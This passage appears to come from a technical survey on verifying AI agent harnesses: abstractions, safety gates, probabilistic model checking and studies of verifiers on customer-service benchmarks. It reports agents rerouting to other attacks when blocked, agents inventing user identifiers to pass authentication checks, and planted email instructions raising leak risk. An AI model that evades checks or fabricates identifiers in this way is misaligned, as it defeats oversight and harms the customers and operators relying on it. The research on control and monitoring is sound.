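| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The drop to 30 attacks could be chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 29 attacks succeeded only without the 7B gate and 22 succeeded only with it. For the 3B gate, the numbers were 34 and 5. Ray concludes that blocking a call can steer the agent into a different attack. Some of these cases may be variation between runs, since repeating the same 389 episodes without a gate gave 38 successful attacks instead of 45. Dantas and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which agents blocked by a gate made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

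Calibration examples should therefore come from runs with the gate switched on. Even then, changing the threshold can change the agent's proposals again.

### Effects hidden inside a call

The effect of a command such as "run tidy.py" depends on the contents of that script, which the assistant may have written two calls earlier. No program can take any possible script and always determine from its text whether it will send something, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

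Tether traces the command as it runs, so it doesn't need to predict the command's effects. But the tracer then becomes part of the map from real states to abstract ones, and it can also make errors, as it did with hard links.

Without tracing, a sound rule for the office assistant has to assume that any command that can reach the company's files reads a confidential one, so it has to set "uncleared" to true. If the command also has network access, an earlier approval doesn't help, because the reading and the sending happen in one call. The harness would have to refuse every such command or cut off its network access.

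Network isolation helps only if it is actually in place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes test systems that were supposed to be isolated but were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. An abstract model with no step from the test to outside systems would have been false, and checking the model more thoroughly could not have revealed the connection.

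### Translating the requirement

Someone also has to express the requirement in terms of the predicates, and developers increasingly use a language model to do this. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck, and their evidence includes success rates of 24.8% to 34.2% on one benchmark of planning tasks.

Those figures are for models released in 2024. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gave language models descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms or painting floor tiles, and asked them to write each task's starting state and goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A program then converted each answer and a reference solution into graphs, filled in any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched apart from object names.

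Without examples or extra training, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but the right problem only 24.8% of the time. Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. Many of the errors came from adding object types that the supplied definitions didn't include, so the low scores are partly due to notation.

Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair:

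| Model | Semantically correct, no example in the prompt | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The sample is much smaller than the original test set, but the difference is too large for sample size to explain. The survey's range no longer describes what language models can do on this benchmark.

The benchmark is also easier than building an abstraction because, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, it supplies a fixed definition of each domain, including the predicates and the effects of every action. A sound abstraction for an agent most needs to get these parts right. On tasks with durations and quantities, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference solution only 7% to 25% of the time. The test also rejects correct solutions that differ from the reference, so the models' true accuracy on these tasks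 is unknown.

Checking a translation can be as hard as making it. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 translations by hand. The verdicts of their automatic critic, GPT-4.1-mini, matched theirs on 13, but it had accepted three that misrepresented the task.

Sometimes the available predicates can't express the requirement. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals, many of them from people with no experience of PDDL. Half of the goals had no correct translation. Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the goals, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 untranslatable goals. Similarly, an office manager who asks that nothing embarrassing leave the company might get a formula about files labelled confidential.

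A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct model either. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 turned written plans into models that a checker could test. When the output was usable, the verdict on the plan's validity was correct 95.9% of the time. But some of the models that passed didn't fully match the plan's intent. GPT-5 was 99.6% accurate when asked directly whether the plan was valid, so the formal step reduced accuracy on these simple plans.

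### Designing tools so that less needs judging

Developers who favour gates reply that most of these problems come from badly designed interfaces. If the command line is too opaque, they can replace it with typed tools that each do one thing and take arguments in a fixed form. A mail tool might accept only recipients from the company's address list and only attachments from the file store. The harness then has exact values for the relevant facts. Ray cites Progent, which applies symbolic rules to tool calls, as an example of a gate that relies on exact facts.

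Provenance labels, which record where each piece of text came from, can replace some judgements about content. Ray's experiments suggest how much this information matters. In each of 123 pairs of cases, the call and all the text were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge given only the call can do no better than chance at telling them apart. When also given the sources, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier 97% of the time, compared with 56% for one with 3 billion and 50% for one with 0.5 billion. A harness can record the source of every part of the prompt without a judge, because it builds the prompt.

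The office assistant could use the same idea by treating every file as confidential unless it comes from a folder of published documents. A forgotten label would then cause an unnecessary request for approval instead of a leak. Somebody could still save the salary list in that folder, but only a few people need permission to add files to it.

The reply is convincing for payments, recipients and approvals, but weaker for text that the model has rewritten. If the model reads a confidential report and an ordinary one and then writes a summary, the harness can't determine which report each sentence came from. It has to label the whole summary confidential, and deciding whether the summary is safe to send requires judgement again. Typed tools are also little help when the task is to write and run new programs.

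The disagreement is partly about quantities nobody has measured. For a real deployment, researchers could count how many of the company's policies need only exact facts. For the rest, they could collect complete tool calls with their history and have several people label them independently. They could then test the judge with the gate running and attackers free to reword the text. Ray proposes setting a target in advance, for example at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks.

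Researchers could test for hidden effects separately by running the agent's tools under an operating-system tracer and comparing the trace with the effects that the harness recorded. Any file read or network connection missing from the harness's record would be a counterexample to the map itself.

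## Can a finite state stand in for the agent's history?

An abstract state may contain only true facts and still omit something that affects what the agent does next. A language model's next tool call depends on its entire prompt, which may include the whole run so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million-token prompt has 10^5,000,000 possible values. That number is finite, but a checker needs an abstraction with at most a few thousand states, which must still preserve whatever affects the next step.

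How much of the agent's history matters depends on the claim being proved. The proof that the repaired office assistant never leaks needs only one fact about the past, whether a confidential reading is waiting for approval, because the proof already assumes the model may request anything.

Even then, the abstract state has to last as long as the agent's memory. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential salary list on Monday and saves a summary in its notes, and the run ends before anyone approves anything. On Tuesday the harness starts a new run with both flags false. The assistant reads its notes, which count as an ordinary file, and mails the summary to an outside address. The proof holds only if every run starts with nothing confidential in reach. To meet that condition, the harness would have to save the confidentiality flag along with the notes and restore it when the next run starts.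 Notes that contain no secrets can also cause trouble. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which notes written after harmless sessions turned a one-time permission into a standing rule.

Claims about how likely a leak is are harder, because the likelihood depends on the model, and the model responds to the whole prompt.

### What merging does to a probability

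Suppose the office harness has no rule for sending mail, and a learned chain has a single state for "a confidential reading is waiting for approval". That state covers two situations. If the user asked for an internal summary, the chance that the next tool call sends mail outside is 1%. If the user asked for help with answering a client, it is 30%. In the logs, 95% of the cases are of the first kind, so the chain learns

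0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

Then the company gives the assistant to its sales team, and the two situations become equally common. The true figure is now 15.5%, more than six times the learned figure of 2.45%. More data from the old mix would only narrow the confidence interval around the outdated figure. With 10,000 logged cases, the 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 2.8%, and with a million it shrinks to within 0.03 percentage points of 2.45%.

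The chain can also be wrong even if the mix never changes. Suppose the assistant takes ten steps in this state while the user's request stays the same. The chain gives each step a 2.45% chance of an outside mail, whatever happened before, so the chance of at least one in ten steps is 22%. The true chance is 14%, because the mails are concentrated in the few runs that involve a client. If the harm takes two outside mails in a row, the chain's estimate is too low. It gives a 0.06% chance for the next two steps, when the true chance is 0.46%.

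*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves a general version of this for repeated runs that share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task. The probability that all the runs succeed is higher than it would be if the runs were independent, and the probability that at least one succeeds is lower. The paper suggests measuring the increase in the first probability as a quick check for hidden conditions.

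### When merging is exact

A process has the Markov property if the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state. The agent's full concrete state has this property if it includes the outside world, but merging concrete states can destroy it.

Merging is exact under a condition called lumpability. For any two concrete states s and s′ in the same abstract state, and for every abstract state B, it requires

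Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t), where both sums run over the concrete states t in B.

So all situations grouped into one abstract state must have the same chance of moving to each abstract state next. The two office situations fail this requirement because the chance of an outside email is 1% in one and 30% in the other. They would pass the "exact for control" test used to classify agents by their memory, which requires only that the same steps be possible in both.

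Exact lumpability is unlikely to hold for a language model, because changing one word of a prompt usually changes the probabilities a little. Small differences are tolerable in short runs. If the chain's probability for any set of next states is never off by more than ε, its probability for any event within n steps is off by at most nε. An error of 0.1 percentage points per step could grow to 10 points over 100 steps.

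Koohestani and colleagues describe TriCEGAR's map as a "model-irrelevance abstraction", which may merge states only if every action has the same outcome probabilities in each of them. But TriCEGAR's tree splits states only to predict the next tool call, so nothing checks whether those probabilities match in the merged states.

### How far back the influence reaches

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures the influence of earlier turns in a conversation. It compares histories in which a model showed some behaviour in each of the last k turns with histories in which the earliest of those turns lacked it. The difference in what the model does next is the influence of that one turn. The latest turn has by far the largest influence, but the influence of turns two and three steps back is not negligible.

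It can be hard to guess which parts of an agent's history matter. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* reports that after an agent correctly decides one item, it becomes more likely to break the rules on a similar item later in the same session, even with no attacker and no earlier mistake. An abstract state that counts only past violations would merge this agent with one that has never seen a similar item, because both have zero violations.

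Actions in the log that the current model did not take may also matter, and a state that records only the current model's actions would miss them. *History Anchors* (2026), which studies whether a model carries on after unsafe actions already in its log, points out that a faulty planner, a less well-aligned model or an attacker may have put them there.

However, some evidence suggests that well-chosen states can come close to being Markov. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) inferred a sequence of hidden states for reasoning models and tested it for the Markov property. One test checks whether the observed probabilities for two steps match those obtained by applying the one-step probabilities twice. The other checks whether including the step before last improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, and in the large majority of the reasoning models'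 runs it didn't. But the second test favours the simpler chain when a dependence is weak or seldom matters, so it may miss a rare dangerous step's dependence on history.

### Keeping the difference as an unresolved choice

A sound abstraction merges unlike situations without averaging their probabilities. The abstract state for a waiting confidential reading then has two options, one with a 1% chance of an outside mail and one with a 30% chance. This turns the chain into a Markov decision process, and the checker reports a range from 1% to 30%. That range includes the old figure of 2.45%, the 15.5% after the sales team arrives, and the figure for any other mix of the two situations.

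Over ten steps, the probability of at least one outside email is between 9.6% and 97%. This range is correct but too wide to be much use. Adding a predicate for whether the user asked about a client would split the state in two and give an exact probability for each, so refinement also helps here.

The range is sound only if 30% is the highest probability among all the situations the state covers. A tool can calculate this maximum for a program whose code specifies its probabilities, and much of the research on probabilistic abstraction concerns such programs.

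### Counterexamples made of many paths

Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang (2008), in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, adapted the refinement loop to requirements such as "the probability of reaching a bad state is at most 3%". One path is seldom enough to violate such a requirement. Suppose a checker finds four paths to a leak in an abstract model of the office assistant:

| Path | Probability | Can the real system follow it? |
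|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Only if the run starts with a client's request |
| B | 1.5% | No |
| C | 1% | Only if the run starts with a colleague's request |
| D | 0.5% | From either start |

Each of the four paths is below the 3% limit, but together they come to 5%, so the counterexample is the whole set. Dropping B leaves 3.5%, which is still above the limit. But no single run can start with both a client's request and a colleague's. The leaks add up to 2.5% from a client's request and 1.5% from a colleague's, so the counterexample is spurious, even though three of its four paths are real.

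If the abstract model has loops, for instance because the assistant can reread a file any number of times before it sends mail, the number of paths is infinite. Hermanns and colleagues treat the counterexample as a small Markov chain and list its paths from the most probable down. A solver checks each one against the program and finds the starting state from which the real paths have the highest total. There are three possible outcomes:

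- The total exceeds the limit, so the violation is real.
- The total stays within the limit even if every unlisted path is added, so the counterexample is spurious.
- The unlisted paths could tip the balance, so the tool has to list more of them or refine the abstraction and try again.

The tool derives new predicates from the proof that a path is impossible, as SLAM does. If all the listed paths are possible but require different starting states, the tool looks for a predicate that distinguishes those states.

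In tests on network protocols, the method took 306 seconds to check one property of a wireless protocol with 12.6 million states, while the standard tool PRISM took 2,024. With longer data packets, the method took 311 seconds, while PRISM had found no answer after two hours. The method also handled a file-transfer protocol that has infinitely many states because files can be any length above a minimum. On another property of that protocol, where most of the detail mattered, PRISM was faster (26 seconds against 91).

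The method guarantees only an upper bound on the probability. The bound equaled the exact value on the finite protocols, but in general a high bound may mean either that the system is risky or that the abstraction is too coarse.

### Separating ignorance from real choice

A choice in a merged model can be unresolved because the agent has several tool calls available, or because the analyst has merged several situations and does not know which one the agent is in. A Markov decision process does not distinguish these two cases. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, separate them by turning the abstract model into a game. The first player picks the situation within the abstract state, and the second picks an action available in that situation.

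Take an abstract state that covers two situations, with these chances of an eventual leak:

| Situation | If the agent asks for approval | If it sends the mail directly |
|---|---|---|
| Internal request | 5% | 60% |
| Client's request | 10% | 90% |

A single range for all unresolved choices runs from 5% to 90%. The game gives two ranges, 5% to 10% with the safest tool call and 60% to 90% with the riskiest. These show the developer that asking for approval keeps the risk at or below 10% in either situation, which can't be seen from the single range. In an example in the paper, the true lowest probability is 0.15. The game gives a range of 0 to 0.5 for it, while a merged model without the two players gives only 0 to 1.

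The tool also uses the width of each range to guide refinement, so this method doesn't need a counterexample path. The lowest and highest values come from different choices by the first player, and the tool splits the abstract state where those choices differ. In the table, it would separate internal requests from clients' requests. For a finite system, repeated splitting eventually makes the range narrower than any width the user sets.

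The method works well for protocols. In a model of how devices on a network choose their addresses, Kattenbelt and colleagues reduced 2,092,513 states to 855, with lower and upper bounds less than 0.01% apart. The computation took 3,300 seconds. Their prototype builds the full model before shrinking it, which is impossible for an agent with 10^5,000,000 possible prompts. Later tools build the game directly from a program's source code. But an agent's harness code doesn't contain the language model's probabilities, and estimating them from logs brings back the sampling error.

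### Asking the model in every state

One way around sampling is to query the language model in every state that the agent can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do this for agents whose prompt describes only the present situation:

1. The user supplies a Markov decision process for the task, with every state, every action and the probabilities of the results.
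2. A program writes the starting state as a prompt, asks the model for an action and parses the reply.
3. It adds every state that this action can lead to, and asks the model again in each new one.
4. When no new states turn up, the result is a Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability of the bad event exactly.

The prompt contains no history, so the reply depends only on the current state and the Markov property holds by construction. Five small open-weights models were tested on three simple tasks. In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares with holes in the ice, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The last row of the table gives results for small neural networks trained on each task by trial and error.

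| Model | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained networks | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral never fell through the ice, but it stayed safe by not reaching the goal. It could reach only four squares, and the shortest route to the goal covers seven. Current models would presumably do much better on all three tasks, but the method matters more here than the scores.

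The results are exact for one fixed random seed. With the seed fixed, the model gives a single reply to each prompt, and the check covers only those replies, so an agent with a different seed would need its own check. Gross and colleagues would need the probabilities of the other replies to check a model that samples exactly, but the software that ran the models did not provide them.

The method also takes a long time per state. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, took over four hours to produce a chain of 17 states for the frozen lake. The largest chain in the study had 691 states.

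A developer could build an agent to suit this method by having the harness discard the conversation after every step and write a new prompt from a short list of stored facts. Concrete states with the same prompt would then have the same distribution of replies, so a small state could stand in for the history. The agent would forget everything not on the list, which may be acceptable for routine bookings. This design wouldn't work for the office assistant, because a prompt that includes the text of an email has as many versions as there are possible emails.

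### Bounding the probability of a response

If a model samples its replies, one could instead add up the probabilities of those replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt meets a constraint. The constraint can be any fixed program that takes the complete response as input and always returns yes or no.

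A language model produces a response one token at a time, and each run of its network gives the probability of every possible next token. BEAVER arranges the possible responses in a tree. It repeatedly takes the most probable unprocessed branch. If the branch is a complete response, BEAVER checks it against the constraint. Otherwise, it extends the branch with one run of the network.

Suppose a reply is just the name of a tool, and the constraint is that it doesn't request outside mail. The model gives "draft" a probability of 60%, "ask" 25%, "send" 10%, and all other replies together 5%. BEAVER checks the first three and finds that "draft" and "ask" meet the constraint and "send" violates it. The probability of meeting the constraint is therefore between 85% and 90%, depending on how much of the remaining 5% meets it. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops BEAVER, and no other method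 of this kind can resolve all branches above a given probability with fewer runs of the network.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weights models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts meant to elicit leaked email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 281 of 300 prompts as risky for Gemma 3 12B. A second method, which samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, certified 52 and used more than three times as many runs of the network. Insecure code was harder, and 143 of 300 prompts remained undecided for the smallest model.

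Several limits matter for agents:

- BEAVER needs the probability of every next token, so only the developer of a closed model can use it on that model.
- The responses had at most 16 or 32 tokens. The name of a tool and an address might fit, but the body of an email would not, and the number of branches grows quickly with length.
- The bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1, with the model's probabilities left unadjusted.
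- Each bound applies to a single prompt, while an abstract state covers a huge number of them.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers sampled 50 chains for each prompt and bounded only the answer that follows each chain, so their results again included some sampling error. They also found that the reasoning predicted the answer poorly. When a chain drafted code that met the security constraint, the answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. A predicate such as "the reasoning contains a safe plan" would therefore group together some cases with very different risks.

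Running BEAVER on a random sample of prompts gives a statistical bound for the whole population. In the email-address task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. Certifying each sampled prompt removes the error from sampling responses, but the percentage still depends on the population of prompts, just as the 2.45% depended on the mix of requests.

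### What changes after the logs end

The sales team changed only how often each situation occurred. Other changes alter the probabilities within a situation or add new situations.

A model update can change both the 1% and the 30%. If old and new runs go into one count, collecting more logs corrects the estimates only slowly. Suppose the log has 900 cases from an old model with a 1% risk and 100 from its replacement, which has a 10% risk. The combined estimate is 1.9%, less than a fifth of the current risk. Koohestani and colleagues note that agents' behaviour shifts when prompts, tools or environments change. Their prototype periodically rebuilds its model to include newer runs, but it keeps the old runs in the log and counts them equally. Storing the model version with each run and restarting the counts after an update avoids this problem, but leaves little data for a while.

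New tasks can invalidate the range as well as the average. The range from 1% to 30% is sound however common each of the two situations is, but only if there are no others. If the assistant starts handling legal disputes, and the chance of an outside mail there is 60%, the range is no longer sound.

An average over situations is meaningless when an attacker chooses the situation. The highest probability is the relevant one, and even that holds only if the attacker can't create a worse situation. An email that tells the assistant to forward the salary list might raise the chance that it does so from 30% to nearly 100%. Unless someone can bound that chance for every possible email, the claim can't rely on probabilities and has to hold for the harness with any model.

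### How to test whether a state is adequate

Tests on recorded runs take the least effort, but they differ in what they can detect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tried two tests on 15 artificial sets of runs in which the next state depended partly on the step before last. The test of how soon runs succeed found no problem in any set, while the test for a two-step memory flagged all 15. Neither test raised a false alarm on 30 sets that came from a simple chain.

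A state that records the last two steps might not help with the office assistant, since the user's request may be twenty steps back. It is more effective to split the logs by the suspected fact and compare the results. Among 1,000 logged cases in the original mix, about 10 of the 950 internal requests (1%) and 15 of the 50 clients' requests (30%) would lead to an outside mail, a difference that is easy to detect. Dhodapkar and Pishori in effect made such a split when they fitted a separate chain to each kind of task. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general test, which assumes no particular form for the data and can help to choose which variables the state should include.

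Logs can't reveal differences between situations that never occurred in them. A more demanding test creates its own cases:

1. Pick two histories that the abstraction maps to the same state but that differ in some other way, such as the user's request, the length of the run or the author of the earlier steps.
2. Let the agent continue many times from the end of each history, as in the test of the disputed commit.
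3. Compare how often each abstract state comes next.
4. If the rates differ by more than a margin fixed in advance, split the state or record the difference as a range.

If the risks after two histories are 1% and 30%, 50 continuations from each would almost always reveal the difference. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 continuations from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone trying to break the abstraction should choose the pairs of histories, because its designer has probably already included every difference that came to mind. The pairs should include histories with planted instructions and with correct decisions on similar items. The company would have to rerun the test after each model update, because two histories that led to the same behaviour in the old model may not do so in the new one.

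## What does precision cost?

When a test like this finds a difference, the remedy is to split a state, which makes the model larger. Each new predicate can double the number of abstract states, so 10 predicates give up to 1,024 and 20 give up to 1,048,576. An abstraction that is fine enough to be useful may be too large to check or to learn from the available runs.

### Too many states, too little data

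A model checker can handle a million states. PRISM took about half an hour to check one property of the wireless protocol model with 12.6 million states. Forty predicates could give about a trillion states, which is too many to list one by one, although tools that process whole sets of states together can sometimes handle far more states than tools that list them individually.

A learned model runs out of data long before that. At 1,000 observations per state, 20 predicates would take more than a billion recorded steps. The SWE-agent logs contain about 174,000 steps, from 2,000 runs averaging 87 steps each. That is enough for seven predicates (128 states) but not eight.

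The doubling is a worst case, since many combinations never occur. The repaired office assistant could reach only three of its sixteen combinations. But runs don't visit the reachable states evenly. If a state comes up once in 100,000 steps, it takes 100 million steps to observe it 1,000 times, however small the model is.

Finer states also leave less evidence for each transition. Suppose a log has 1,000 observations of a state in which the next call is a leak 1% of the time, or about ten leaks. If three more predicates split that state evenly into eight, each new state has 125 observations. Even if the true rate is still 1% in all eight, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them has no recorded leak. A model learned without smoothing would then assign a leak from that state zero probability.

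### False alarms over long runs

A coarser model needs less data and less checking time, but if it is sound, it raises more false alarms. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly interrupting each harmless step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of interrupting a clean 50-step run at least once. For a 500-step run, the chance is over 99%. To interrupt only 5% of clean 50-step runs, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

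False alarms disrupt fewer runs if they cluster. If they all come from one unusual tool, the 1% of steps that raise false alarms might be half the steps in 2% of the runs, and the other 98% would finish uninterrupted. A rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how much false alarms affect users unless the developer also reports how many clean runs the monitor interrupts.

### Who pays for a coarse model

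Making a check of the harness more precise takes computing time and then expert labour, because someone has to examine each alarm and either supply the missing predicate or change the harness. A learned model needs data, and its users lose work when the threshold is strict, as ProbGuard's household tests showed.

A gate avoids the growth in states because it follows one abstract state through one run. With ten more predicates, it has to update ten more values, while a checker may have to explore a thousand times as many states. A gate's main drawbacks are that its rules take work to write and that crude rules block legitimate work.

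*LEANGUARD* illustrates this trade-off. For the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, the researchers reviewed and corrected 45 rules by hand, in 583 lines of Lean. With these rules and an explanation after each refusal, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could be due to chance. For another benchmark, DTap, the researchers used a much cruder policy that let agents read but not write. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut agents' success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of DTap, where ordinary tasks rarely require writing, the same policy barely reduced agents' success on those tasks.

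The benchmarks differ as well as the policies, so *NOMOS* offers a cleaner comparison, between two rule sets that differ in only one predicate. In a simulated Slack workspace, one of its compiled rules never fired because it looked for an argument that the tool didn't have. The compiler then replaced the predicate with a broader one that refuses any target the user hasn't named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. A rule that also accepted, say, a team's usual channels might block less, but someone would have to write and test that predicate.

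Precision can vary a lot between checks in the same gate. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four fixed checks in front of an airline agent. All 161 refusals by the cancellation check were correct, but only 5% of another check's refusals were. An average over the four would not show which check needs repair.

### Refining only where the property needs it

Property-directed refinement avoids much of the growth by adding a predicate only after a false alarm shows that the proof needs it. If a harness tracks 20 yes-or-no facts, a model of all of them may have a million states, but the guarantee for the repaired office assistant needs only two. Each guarantee can also have its own abstraction. Ten guarantees that each depend on four separate facts take ten checks of at most 16 states each, while a joint model of all 40 facts could have a trillion states.

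The saving is smaller for claims about probability, because the model also has to separate situations in which the agent behaves differently, such as requests from colleagues and from clients, even if the guarantee doesn't mention them.

TriCEGAR doesn't get this saving, because it splits on whatever best predicts the next tool call. That rule can leave out a predicate that matters for safety, as in the office assistant example, and it may also split on facts unrelated to leaks. If the assistant usually opens the weekly report on Mondays, the day of the week predicts the next call, but splitting on it divides the data without helping the proof.

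Dantas and colleagues suggest concentrating refinement on high-risk steps and abstracting away low-risk ones, such as read-only queries. This can be sound if the merged model keeps every possible step, but which steps are low-risk depends on the property. For the office assistant, reading a confidential file changes nothing in the file store, yet the guarantee depends on it. Refinement would have to separate that read from other read-only queries again after the first false alarm.

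### The study behind the "verifier tax"

The most quoted evidence on blocked work is what Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax. They report that a verifier stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. They attribute this to the agents finding ways around the blocks. Both figures come from one study, and its results support only part of their account.

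Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used the 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They tested two small open-weights models, GPT-OSS-20B with a limit of 15 turns and GLM-4-9B with a limit of 30, in three designs:

- The model calls tools directly.
- The model plans, proposes a call and then checks its own proposal for general mistakes, using a separate prompt for each role.
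- The design is the same, but the verifier's prompt also contains the company's safety rules.

If the verifier rejects a call, the agent can revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the harness executes the last proposal anyway, so the verifier is not a gate in the sense of the earlier proofs. With three runs per task, the study had 2,970 runs. An audit script looked for changes made before the agent had verified the customer's identity, irreversible actions taken without the customer's explicit consent, and made-up identifiers. A success counted as safe only if the run contained none of these.

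| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed safely, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any row. The study shows that this verifier didn't raise the rate of safe completion (SSR) much, but the survey's table of evidence words the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR". With the verifier, the agents used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

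The verifier caught 94% of non-compliant proposals for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the best result of any setting. Yet the audit found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of the same model's retail runs. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier and the audit counted different things. That may have happened because the verifier's prompt requires it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so an agent could look up an invented customer without being stopped.

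The study also does not show that blocking drove agents to invent identifiers. In its main example, which ran without a verifier, a customer hesitates to give personal details, and the agent looks up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead. Blocking may still push an agent towards another violation, as Ray's experiment suggests, but here the agents invented identifiers without being blocked.

Other limits affect the numbers themselves:

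- The finding that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered from a safety rejection in retail rests on three cases.
- To cross-check the audit script, the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.
- Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known errors in grading or specification for 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which are probably the ones the study used.
- For GPT-OSS-20B, at most 26% of airline runs contained a violation, but these included nearly all the successful runs and hardly any failed ones. Failed runs may seldom have got as far as changing a booking, or the audit may have been too strict about successful ones.

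### Later tests of the same question

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of these figures. The closest later test is *NOMOS*, in which a company evaluated its own gate on τ²-bench. The gate applies fixed rules instead of asking a language model, and the researchers measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. With a 26-billion-parameter agent, safe completion rose from 32.4% to 47.6% on airline tasks and from 41.0% to 47.8% on retail tasks.

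The retail gain depends on the interpretation of the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, safe completion was already 47.1% without the gate, and the gain nearly disappears. The airline gain remains under either interpretation, but much of it may come from the agent making fewer changes. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, safe completion on airline tasks rose from 18.4% to 46.8%, although the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. It therefore changed nothing in at least 89 of its 117 successful runs. In many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the airline forbids, and the correct outcome is a refusal.

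Reddy and colleagues also found that their four checks raised GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave nearly the same increase. They measured task completion, not safe completion. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so a forbidden cancellation spoils the final result unless something blocks it. The retail tools already enforce many of their own conditions, and the checks added little there.

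So blocking doesn't inevitably cost completed work, and where a violation would ruin the task, it can save some.

### Coarse abstraction, single-step checks or the agent?

The verifier in Sah and colleagues' study kept no safety state between turns. It did not check whether an identifier came from the customer or from an earlier tool result, which a harness could compute exactly. Sah and colleagues propose adding this check. It would block invented identifiers, but the agent would still have to ask for the real one and finish the task.

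Dantas and colleagues put more blame on checking actions one at a time, and call for policies that cover whole plans. Safety alone doesn't require this, since Ray's theorem shows that a gate can enforce a safety property call by call if its state includes the relevant history. Looking ahead can help the agent finish, but adding plan verification in Soteria raised safe completion by only two percentage points, compared with ten for the gate.

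Even without a verifier, the agent almost never completed a task safely, which suggests that the low completion rate comes from the agent itself. In a separate retail test of GPT-OSS-20B, doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised completion only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and higher limits didn't raise it further.

Agents also rarely complete an action after a guard refuses it. In *LEANGUARD*'s customer-service tests, they later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of denied actions after a bare refusal, and 9.1% when the guard named the rule and gave a hint. Some of the denied actions should never be carried out, so the ideal rate is well below 100%. But newer agents also complete fewer tasks under strict rules. *Permission Denied* (2026) placed coding agents under a strict permission policy and confirmed that 82 of 89 tasks still had a permitted solution. On a reduced pool of tasks,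 the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

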